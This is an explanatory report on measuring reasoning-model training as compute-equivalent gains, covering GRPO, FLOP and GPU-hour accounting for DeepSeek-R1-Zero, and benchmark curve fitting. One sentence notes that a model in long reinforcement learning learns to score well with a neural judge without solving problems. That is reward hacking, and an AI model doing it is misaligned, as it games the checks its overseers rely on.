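# Compute-equivalent gains from reinforcement learning for reasoning models

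## What reasoning training is and what a compute-equivalent gain measures

Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. Developers make them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and most leading developers have since adopted the method. A compute-equivalent gain measures the benefit of this training as the factor by which the model's original, much larger training run would have had to grow to raise its test score by the same amount.

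### The stages of training

Every reasoning model begins with pretraining. The developer feeds a neural network a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the network's weights until it predicts the next token well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, puts this stage at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication.

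A pretrained model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. Developers correct this in post-training by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers and then, usually, applying reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs people prefer. Strictly, "base model" means a model that has only been pretrained. In comparisons of reasoning models, it means the model before reasoning training, which has often already been instruction-tuned. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model usually compared with o1, is one example.

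Chain of thought, the working a model writes out, is older than reasoning models. By 2022 researchers knew that a model does better at arithmetic and logic if the prompt includes a few step-by-step solutions to imitate. But according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, models such as the original GPT-4 showed sharply diminishing returns when users prompted them to write longer chains. Reasoning RL (reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers reached through written reasoning) trains the model to use longer chains effectively.

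Suppose one competition problem in the training set is to count the positive integers below 1,000 that are multiples of 7 but not of 5. There are 142 multiples of 7, and 28 of those are also multiples of 5, so the answer is 114. The model writes, say, eight attempts, which researchers call rollouts, each with its own chain of thought. Three arrive at 114. Two fail to exclude the multiples of 5 and give 142, one wrongly counts 1,001 and gives 115, and the last two run on without finishing. A short program compares each final answer with the stored one and awards 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The training step then adjusts the weights to make the text of the three successful attempts more probable and that of the other five less so. The process repeats with each subsequent problem.

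A score of this kind is a verifiable reward, because a program can compute it without human judgement. For code, the program runs unit tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on training its own reasoning model, describes the method for mathematics. The model must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule can check it. DeepSeek did not use neural networks as judges on these tasks, reasoning that a model in a long reinforcement learning run tends to find ways to score well with such a judge without solving the problem.

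The model is rewarded only for reaching the correct answer and for keeping to the format. An attempt that makes two mistakes but reaches the correct answer of 114 by luck earns as much as a clean derivation. No one instructs the model to think for longer or to recheck its work. Both habits appeared anyway in DeepSeek's run, and the average response grew longer as training went on.

In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) contrast this with earlier reinforcement learning, which aimed to make language models follow instructions and converse naturally. They write that by October 2025 the leading models typically combined the newer kind with more inference compute, or more computation each time the model answers.

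The size of o1's improvement was puzzling because its training seemed to use little extra compute. In OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74.4% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, with one attempt at each (pass@1). GPT-4o solved 9.3% according to the results table and 12% according to the main text. o1 scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 94.8% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, compared with 50.6% and 60.3% for GPT-4o. A developer would ordinarily expect to need a far bigger pretraining run for gains this large. The announcement gives no compute figure, but it describes the training as "highly data-efficient", and Epoch AI later judged that reasoning training had most likely added less than 20% to the training compute of the models it compared. Some of the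 gap came from longer thinking at run time, since OpenAI mostly tested o1 at its maximum setting.

### Equivalent compute as a unit

Test scores are an awkward unit for saying how much o1 gained. The lead over GPT-4o is 65 points on AIME, 35 on MATH and 27 on GPQA Diamond, and there is no telling from those figures whether 27 points of science are worth more or less than 35 points of mathematics. Pretraining compute offers a common unit, because adding more of it raises scores on a wide range of tests in a fairly regular way. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is a ratio:

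CEG = C_equivalent / C_base

C_base is the pretraining compute of the model before the enhancement. C_equivalent is the pretraining compute a model without the enhancement would need to reach the enhanced model's score.

Suppose a laboratory pretrains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, and it scores 40% on a mathematics test. Reasoning RL raises the score to 60%. The laboratory has also trained larger models without reasoning RL and found that each doubling of pretraining compute adds five points. Matching that 20-point gain through pretraining alone would take four doublings, so C_equivalent is 16 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the CEG is 16.

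Calculating a CEG doesn't require building the larger model, which is sometimes impossible. Epoch AI points out that a very large CEG can imply a pretraining run that would need more text than exists.

The gain can also be defined as the compute the enhancement would save at a fixed score. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses this definition and lets the saving vary with scale, through a function f(C) such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The two definitions agree if the factor is the same at every scale, but it may not be. In that paper's experiments, as reported in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A CEG is therefore specific to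 a scale as well as to a test.

### The survey of 2023

Compute-equivalent gain predates reasoning models. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) devised it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare post-training enhancements, meaning any techniques that improve a model after its initial training. They acknowledge a similar measure by Hilton, Tang and Schulman, who had rated a model's "intrinsic performance" by the least training compute needed to achieve the same result. Ideally, a researcher takes a model trained with compute C and measures its score with and without the enhancement. The researcher then estimates the compute C′ that an unenhanced model would need to reach the higher score, and divides C′ by C to get the gain. The models should also all come from one family and make the best possible use of their compute.

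The survey used a rougher method. It covered fourteen enhancements in five groups: tools, prompting, scaffolding (software that organises many calls to a model into one piece of work), choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments. For each enhancement, they looked in a paper for a case where a small model with the enhancement beat a bigger model without it. The bigger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's gives a lower bound on the CEG.

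Toolformer, for example, is a model of about 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Pretraining took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP for Toolformer and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, so on these tests the tools helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in pretraining compute. Teaching the model to use them took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of its pretraining compute. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

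Six of the survey's entries give an idea of the spread:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of pretraining) | Inference cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |
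| Fine-tuning on the model's own coding solutions, once a program has checked them | over 22 on coding puzzles | about 0.04% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | about 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT: human demonstrations plus reinforcement learning from human feedback | over 3,900 at following instructions, nothing on many language tests | about 0.31% | 1 |

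Most of the gains were above 5, and many were above 20. Epoch AI's summary, published under the same title, gives 5 to 30 as the typical range on relevant tests. The one-time compute required was usually below 1% of pretraining compute, sometimes below 0.01%, and never more than about 10%. The compute needed to run the model varied much more. It often did not change, but techniques that generate many candidate solutions could multiply it a hundredfold or more.

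Davidson and colleagues say they have little confidence in any single figure, and the estimate for chain-of-thought prompting shows why. The gain of 9 is based on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size, so extra compute looked less useful than it was and the prompting looked better. When they repeated the estimate on a different set of models, the CEG fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests out of eight. The eighth gave no meaningful answer because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 is also doubtful, because it comes from human preference ratings, which the training had optimised for. Selection probably inflates the figures throughout the table too, since researchers like to report the tests on which their method does best.

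I would not read any of these numbers as a statement about general ability.

Davidson and colleagues likewise point out that an enhancement with a CEG of 5 on one test may be less useful overall than five times the training compute, because extra pretraining tends to improve performance on all kinds of tasks, while most enhancements help only with some.

Of the fourteen enhancements, the one closest to reasoning RL is training on coding puzzles. The model wrote puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter removed the solutions that failed, and the developers fine-tuned the model on the rest. But none of the enhancements was large-scale reinforcement learning on correct answers.

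At the end of 2023, before any reasoning model was on the market, Davidson and colleagues argued that few organisations could afford to pretrain a frontier model (they cite about $50 million of computing for GPT-4), but many more could afford to add improvements equivalent to a training run five or twenty times larger. They concluded that rules aimed only at large training runs would miss much of the progress, and that developers should leave a safety buffer for abilities that later improvements might unlock. The early reasoning models seemed to fit this view well, with a gain that Epoch AI puts at very roughly tenfold for o1.

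### Score, equivalent compute and cost

Arguments about reasoning models can easily confuse the gain in score, the gain in equivalent compute (the CEG) and the gain net of cost. In the hypothetical case above, the score rises by 20 points and the CEG is 16. The CEG for a given rise in score depends entirely on how much additional pretraining compute improves scores on that test. If each doubling of compute added ten points, a 20-point gain would give a CEG of only 4. If each doubling added half a point, the CEG would be about a trillion, which would mostly reflect how little pretraining helps on that test.

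The net gain also counts the compute used by the enhancement itself. If r is the compute used for reasoning RL divided by the compute used for pretraining, total training compute is (1 + r) times C_base, and the net gain in training compute is CEG / (1 + r). With r at 0.02, a CEG of 16 shrinks to a net gain of 15.7. With r at 1, the net gain is 8. With r at 15, it falls to 1, which is no gain, since the laboratory could have reached the same score by using all of that compute for pretraining. This calculation excludes inference, although every answer requires extra inference compute.

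For most of the techniques in the 2023 survey, r was below 0.01, so the CEG was a good approximation of the net gain. The approximation gets worse as reinforcement learning runs grow from what Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, calls "a very low base".

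## How a reinforcement learning run works and how its compute is counted

The net gain from reasoning RL depends on r, which is RL compute as a share of pretraining compute. Most developers don't publish r, so outsiders have to estimate it from public training settings. DeepSeek has published the most information. It trained its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying only reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model without instruction tuning. Its better-known successor, R1, also went through rounds of fine-tuning.

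### One training step

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For R1-Zero, each step took 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each, which makes 512 rollouts. A program scored them all. GRPO then compares each rollout only with the others written for the same question. With R for the reward, the advantage of rollout i in a group of G is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

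In the earlier counting problem, three of the eight rollouts earned 1 and five earned 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If only one rollout had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, because the formula gives more weight to a rare success. If all eight had succeeded or all had failed, every advantage would be zero. The model learns nothing from such a group, although generating it takes as much compute as any other. Developers therefore try to remove questions that are too easy or too hard. For the reasoning model in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia had a smaller model attempt each question eight times and discarded those it solved in 75% or more of its attempts.

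The update then changes the weights to increase the average of this quantity over the rollouts:

min(q_i A_i, clip(q_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL

Here q_i is the probability that the current model assigns to rollout i, divided by the probability assigned by the version that generated it. Training raises q_i when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The clip removes any benefit from moving q_i more than ε away from 1, which keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. The last term penalizes drift from a frozen reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest model every 400 steps.

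The ratio can differ from 1 because the model does not generate new rollouts at every step. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, which DeepSeek split randomly into 16 batches of 512, using each batch for one step.

The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. GRPO saves memory and compute mainly by using the group's average score as the baseline instead. PPO's prediction is also hard to make for long chains of thought, since the first model may later retract what it has just written.

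### From rollouts to FLOP

The compute for a run is a product of four numbers:

cost = rollouts × tokens per rollout × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a single token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token because the model is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

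A forward pass, which predicts the next token, takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about 4. Pretraining needs one of each for every token, which gives the usual figure of 6. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates the token (2) and then processes it again in the update (6), for a total of 8. Running the reference copy over the same text adds another 2. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) breaks down a GRPO step in the same way. Generation is therefore a quarter of the arithmetic without the reference copy and a fifth with it.

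Epoch AI also used 8 for R1-Zero, but calculated it differently. It assumed that the update could reuse the forward pass from generation, and it doubled the compute for that pass to 4 because DeepSeek-V3's attention mechanism does an unusual amount of arithmetic when it generates long answers. Counting every pass, with the heavier attention, would give about 12. The calculations below use 8 so that they can be compared with Epoch AI's, but the true figure may be 50% higher.

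Scoring answers can also add to a run's compute. Matching an answer against a stored one takes almost none, but Nvidia had a 70-billion-parameter model judge whether each answer matched. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the total into rollouts, updates and reward evaluation, and argue that a single FLOP figure leaves out too much. In their experiments on a small model, the best-scoring runs used about 72% of their FLOP for updates when rewards were rule-based, and 44% when a 7-billion-parameter model scored the individual reasoning steps.

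Published counts can also be incomplete. According to *Planner-R1* (2025), the FLOP counter in VERL, a software library for this kind of training, counts only the updates. It omits generation and the reference pass, which make up 4 of the 10 FLOP in the plain count above.

### R1-Zero's compute, counted again

When Epoch AI estimated the compute used for DeepSeek's reasoning RL in January 2025, DeepSeek had not yet said how many questions went into each step or how many answers the model wrote to each. Epoch AI used 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and took about 8,000 steps and an average answer length of 4,000 tokens from the paper's figures. These assumptions give 524 million rollouts, about 2.1 trillion tokens and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,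 so reasoning RL seemed to have used around 20% as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI called the batch size the biggest source of uncertainty and thought the estimate could easily be too high by a factor of two.

It was about 100 times too high, at least in the number of rollouts. The later version of DeepSeek's paper gives 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts, or 5.3 million. The last three rows of this table are this report's arithmetic, using 8 FLOP per parameter per token throughout:

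| Assumptions | Rollouts | Mean tokens | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2025 | 524 million | 4,000 | 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| Disclosed settings | 5.3 million | 4,000 | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 0.2% |
| Disclosed settings, longer answers | 5.3 million | 10,000 | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.5% |
| Disclosed settings, every answer at the length limit | 5.3 million | 39,700 | 6.3 × 10²² | 1.9% |

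The mean length over the whole run is the main unknown. Answers grew as training went on, and they jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, so 4,000 may be too low. The bottom row is a deliberately absurd case, and even there the share stays near 2%. (Attention costs more in very long answers, which would push that row up somewhat.)

DeepSeek's figures for the size of R1-Zero's training set are inconsistent. At 32 questions a step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions. DeepSeek says this was 1.6 passes through the training set, which implies a set of 208,000 questions, but the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions. I can't tell which number is wrong. If R1-Zero made 1.6 passes through the smaller set, it generated about 2 million rollouts,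 and the shares shrink by more than half.

The correction has little effect on the net gain. A CEG of 10 gives a net gain of 8.3 if r is 0.2 and 9.95 if r is 0.005. The correction matters more for guesses about other models, because Epoch AI later suggested the 20% figure as a possible baseline for o1.

### Why the share of chip time is larger

DeepSeek's supplement also has a table of costs, given in GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chip and priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The last column compares these GPU-hours with the 2.66 million that Epoch AI calculated for pretraining DeepSeek-V3.

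| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost | Share of pretraining GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 | 5.5% |

The *Nature* version first reported these costs in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 is in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model.

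The GPU time is a second, independent reason to reject the January estimate. R1-Zero trained on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. To perform 6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, each GPU would have had to sustain 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is above the peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ that Epoch AI assumed.

But 3.8% is still some 8 to 20 times the share in FLOP, so the chips must have spent most of the run doing very little arithmetic. By the calculations above, R1-Zero's training used between 1% and 3% of the chips' peak speed, compared with about 23% in pretraining. Epoch AI had considered a figure as low as 5% and dismissed it as unrealistic. It estimated that this phase cost about $1 million, which was five times too high. The estimate was only that far off because Epoch AI assumed far too many rollouts, which raised it, and far too efficient a run, which lowered it.

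Reinforcement learning uses less of a chip's peak arithmetic speed than pretraining does, mostly because the model has to generate text. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once and use each weight it reads from memory in many multiplications. A model writing an answer has to finish each token before starting the next. The chips have to read the weights again for each new token, and they spend most of their time waiting for memory. Developers reduce this waste by generating many answers at once, so that each read serves all of them, but the chips can still be far from fully used. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives an example in which an Nvidia H20 generates 64 answers at once and reaches just 12% of its peak arithmetic speed while using 80% of its memory bandwidth. A chip with faster arithmetic and the same memory would reach a smaller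 share of its peak. DeepSeek-V3 is a partial exception, since its attention mechanism does enough arithmetic on long texts to keep the chips busier.

The other problem is that answers vary widely in length. If the update has to wait for the whole batch, a few very long rollouts hold up everything else. In the runs described in *BatchGen* (2026), the last eight or fewer of 256 rollouts took 30–80% of generation time, while most of the 16 GPUs were idle. In four set-ups with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, idle chips and shrinking batches wasted 17–40% of all GPU-hours (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, *TIDE*, 2026). That alone would not explain a gap of 8 to 20 times, but these were small models on at most eight chips.

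The problem was probably worse for R1-Zero. Its 10,400 steps required 650 rounds of generation, each lasting 18 minutes on average, including 16 updates. DeepSeek's public service produced about 50 tokens per second for each user at the time. At that speed, an answer would take 11 minutes to reach the original length limit and 22 minutes to reach the later one. Waiting for the longest answers could have filled most of the run, even though DeepSeek sped them up by having the model guess several tokens ahead. The 8,192 rollouts in a round also came to only 16 per GPU at the start, and fewer as answers finished.

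Other developers report the same imbalance. *BatchGen* reports that generation takes 60–80% of training time, and *ROSE* (2026) reports over 70%, even though generation is the smaller part of the arithmetic. Nvidia also found generation to be the dominant part of each step, and made it 1.8 times faster, mainly by using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

Some laboratories no longer wait for every rollout to finish before updating the model. Reflection AI continued training its Beam model while slow rollouts were still in progress, even if the weights changed partway through an answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a median of 12 minutes per rollout, but in about one in five training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. Reflection AI used between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs for generation for every GPU used for updates. Training this way can be unstable because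 the model learns partly from answers generated by slightly older versions of itself.

I would base r on GPU-hours, even though a CEG is a ratio of FLOP. The net gain depends on what else the developer could have done with the same resources, and the resource it gives up is chip time. With another 101,000 GPU-hours, DeepSeek could have pretrained V3 for 3.8% longer. I would therefore use 0.04 for R1-Zero, or 0.055 with R1 and its data included. I would treat the FLOP-based range of 0.002 to 0.005 as a measure of how little arithmetic the learning itself required.

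### Models taught on another model's reasoning

Two other developers have published enough for an estimate, and both figures look low. Nvidia used 140,000 H100 GPU-hours for reasoning RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI converts this to about 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the model Nvidia started from. The conversion assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. If they ran only as fast as the chips in R1-Zero's run, the total would be nearer 10²² FLOP. Nvidia's run used more GPU-hours than R1-Zero's.

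Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute used in pretraining. The estimate is based on a model with 14 billion parameters trained for 90 steps, each with 64 problems, 8 answers per problem and a guessed 10,000 tokens per answer. Epoch AI gives this figure for Phi-4-reasoning, but that version was trained without reinforcement learning.

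These estimates miss some of the training that teaches a model to reason, because a model can learn to reason well by training on another model's responses, without any reasoning RL of its own. Microsoft first fine-tuned Phi-4 on 1.4 million responses written by OpenAI's o3-mini. The settings in the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), 16,000 steps of 32 sequences with up to 32,000 tokens each, imply up to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 35 times the compute used in the reinforcement learning that followed. Nvidia likewise trained its model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 before starting reinforcement learning. It reports that fine-tuning brought the model close to R1's level, and that reinforcement learning was needed to surpass it.

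R1-Zero had to find successful lines of reasoning by trial and error. A model trained on a million worked examples from a finished reasoning model already reasons this way before its own reinforcement learning begins, so that run adds only the last part of the improvement. The rest depends on compute that OpenAI and DeepSeek spent on earlier models. Dividing the whole improvement by the compute used in the model's own reinforcement learning therefore greatly overstates the method's efficiency.

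The same thing happened within DeepSeek. R1 took only 41,000 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero, but it began with fine-tuning on examples that DeepSeek had made by cleaning up R1-Zero's output. R1-Zero in turn started from V3. DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but it acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain V3 included many answers written by those models, and that pretraining had exposed V3 to a good deal of worked reasoning. Some of the compute that went into learning to reason was therefore part of pretraining and is not included in these GPU-hours.

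### What the counts leave out

All of these figures are for final training runs. Before R1-Zero, DeepSeek tried its method on a model with 30 billion parameters, using a different type of chip. Its cost table omits that work, as well as the failed approaches that the supplement discusses under "Unsuccessful Attempts". Epoch AI suspects that the full cost of developing a reasoning model may be far above that of the main run, since a laboratory has to test many combinations of problems and rewards, but no developer has published its research costs. Pretraining estimates also exclude trial runs, so the omission makes r too low only if reinforcement learning needed more experiments than pretraining did, relative to the size of the final run. It probably did, because the method was so new.

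Problems and the means of checking them also cost money, much of which is not spent on GPU time. DeepSeek needed its own test cases to train on more than 7,600 programming-contest problems, because the contest sites keep theirs private. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate the tests, and DeepSeek kept the tests that accepted known correct solutions and caught known wrong ones. Tasks that involve using a computer require more resources. Reflection AI bought, collected or generated several million tasks for Beam and kept fewer than one million. It also ran more than 20 clusters of machines just to provide the isolated environments in which the model attempted them.

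## How a benchmark score is converted into pretraining compute

DeepSeek's reasoning RL took only a few per cent of the GPU time that pretraining took, so for the early reasoning models the net gain is almost the same as the CEG. The CEG is much harder to determine because it depends on a pretraining run that nobody carried out, such as one for a larger GPT-4o that would have matched o1 without reasoning training. Researchers estimate the size of that run by fitting a curve to the scores of existing models and extending it to a higher score.

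### Fitting the curve

Epoch AI used the following procedure in its analysis of o1, about a year after the model's release:

1. Choose a benchmark, and collect the scores and training compute of several non-reasoning models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the scores as a function of the logarithm of compute.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. This is C_equivalent.
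4. Divide it by the training compute of the base model (here an instruction-tuned one).

A straight line would eventually predict scores above 100%, which is why the curve has to bend. With p for the score as a fraction and C for compute, the sigmoid is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + k log₁₀ C))

where a shifts the curve sideways and k sets its steepness. The same equation can be rearranged as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + k log₁₀ C

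The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. At 50% the odds are even and the log-odds are 0. At 76% the odds are a little over 3 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.15. On this scale the S-curve becomes a straight line, and every tenfold increase in compute adds k. Subtracting the base model's log-odds from the reasoning model's removes a, which leaves

CEG = 10^(change in log-odds / k)

Suppose reasoning training raises a score from 50% to 76%, which is close to the gap between GPT-4o and o1 on GPQA Diamond. The change in log-odds is 1.15. The gain then depends only on the slope:

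| Slope k (log-odds per tenfold compute) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 19 |

The slope is in the exponent, so an error in the slope distorts large gains more than small ones. If the true slope is 10% lower than the fitted one, a gain of 9 should have been 12, a gain of 100 should have been 167, and a gain of 1,000 should have been over 2,000. Large CEGs are therefore the least reliable, even when the scores are accurate.

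The short formula and Epoch AI's four steps agree only if the base model lies exactly on the curve. If the curve predicts 45% for a base model that scored 50%, and the slope is 1.2, the four steps give a gain of 13 where the formula gives 9. The difference arises because the base model is unusually good for its compute. The formula doesn't count that advantage as part of the gain. It also doesn't need the base model's compute, which helps with GPT-4o because OpenAI has never published that figure. Errors in the other models' compute figures can still change the slope, and those figures are rough. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 4.4 × 10²⁵.

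Models scatter widely around any such curve. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. After they adjusted for compute, release period and developer, models at the 90th percentile still used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH collection, the ratio was 186. A tenfold gain between two unrelated models from the same laboratory would therefore be unremarkable. Such a gain means more if one model was built from the other, because whatever made the base model unusual then affects both scores. The reliability of a CEG for o1 therefore depends on the assumption that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o.

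### Too few models

Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve only as a fallback, and their rule was to have scores for at least three sizes of unenhanced model. They broke this rule when estimating the gain on a question-answering test from LATS, a program that has a language model explore and compare several courses of action. Their only baseline was a 15-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they assumed were a factor of ten apart in compute. LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent, so they estimated a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400, which they called very uncertain. Their straight-line fits for Minerva, Google's model fine-tuned on scientific papers, gave gains of 1,700 on MATH, and 1,200,000 when the model also took a majority vote over many answers. They judged some of these figures implausibly high.

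Data was still scarce in 2025. Epoch AI could not fit a good curve for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok families because it had too few models with known compute, and it had no compute estimates for Gemini. Meta's Llama family has well-documented compute but no clear reasoning model.

Llama is still good for testing the method. In Epoch AI's results for GPQA Diamond, the three Llama 3.1 models score 25%, 45% and 51%. Meta trained them with about 7 × 10²³, 7.9 × 10²⁴ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (the first figure is Epoch AI's for the previous 8-billion-parameter Llama). Here is what the same rise from 50% to 76% is worth on slopes fitted to these scores:

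| Llama 3.1 models used | Slope k | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8B and 70B | 0.86 | 22 |
| All three | 0.68 | 50 |
| 70B and 405B | 0.35 | 1,800 |

The choice of models changes the answer by a factor of more than 80. In the bottom row, only six points separate the two larger models, and Epoch AI lists a standard deviation of two to three points for each score. The true slope could therefore easily be half or double the fitted value.

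### Scores near chance and near the ceiling

The smallest Llama scores 25% on a test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. Denain reports in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP score little or no better than chance on GPQA Diamond. Some, including a 34-billion-parameter model that scored 6%, do worse than chance because they get the answer format wrong. Multiple-choice scores flatten out at the guessing rate at low compute, but a plain sigmoid falls towards zero.

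The usual correction rescales the score:

p′ = (p − g) / (m − g)

Here g is the score from guessing and m is the highest attainable score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this correction to a coding benchmark and sets any negative result to zero. On GPQA Diamond, with g at 25% and m at 100%, a rise from 50% to 76% becomes a rise from 33% to 68%, and the change in log-odds grows from 1.15 to 1.45. The correction also changes the slope, so 1.45 should be divided by the new slope. In the Llama example, the smallest model's score drops to zero, where log-odds are infinite, so only two usable points remain. The gain calculated from them falls from 1,800 to about 400.

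Correcting for guessing doesn't make the CEG reliable when the base model scores barely above chance. With a corrected slope of 1.2, changing the base model's score from 27% to 30% changes the CEG sixfold, and six lucky guesses on the test's 198 questions would raise the score that much.

The same thing happens near the top of the scoring range. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra first at 96.3%, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* describes the test as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. At a slope of 1.2, four more correct answers correspond to a factor of 1.2 in compute around 50%, but a factor of 2.3 between 94% and 96%. If errors in the questions put the real ceiling at 97%, the latter factor rises to almost 9. GPQA Diamond was well suited to measuring o1, which scored in the middle of the range, but it is of very little use for measuring the gain from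 reasoning training in a current model.

### Better pretraining mixed into the slope

Within a model family, larger models are usually newer. OpenAI improved its data and methods between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so fitting a curve to both models wrongly attributes all of the improvement to compute, which makes the curve too steep and the CEG too small. Epoch AI gives this as a reason its own figures may underestimate the gain from reasoning.

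An invented model family shows the size of the effect. Suppose that, with methods held fixed, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.8 to the log-odds. Each new generation uses ten times the compute of the last, and its better methods are equivalent to another threefold increase. The log-odds then rise by 0.8 × log₁₀ 30, or 1.18, per generation, so the fitted slope is 1.18 per tenfold increase in compute. With that slope, a rise from 50% to 76% converts to a ninefold compute gain, although reaching 76% with the old methods would have taken 28 times the compute. A factor of three is plausible, as Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress in methods was equivalent to 7.5 times the compute between their earliest period, ending in September 2023, and their latest, starting in July 2024.

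Pooling many developers can produce the opposite error. Denain finds that pooled GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, a 26-point improvement corresponds to about 150 times as much compute. But the pool includes models such as DeepSeek-V2, which scored 42% in 2024 with 10²⁴ FLOP, alongside the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 33% with about 20 times as much. Efficient newer models at the low-compute end flatten the fitted line, which inflates the estimated gain. MATH Level 5 scores rise faster, by 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, although Denain describes that trend as much noisier.

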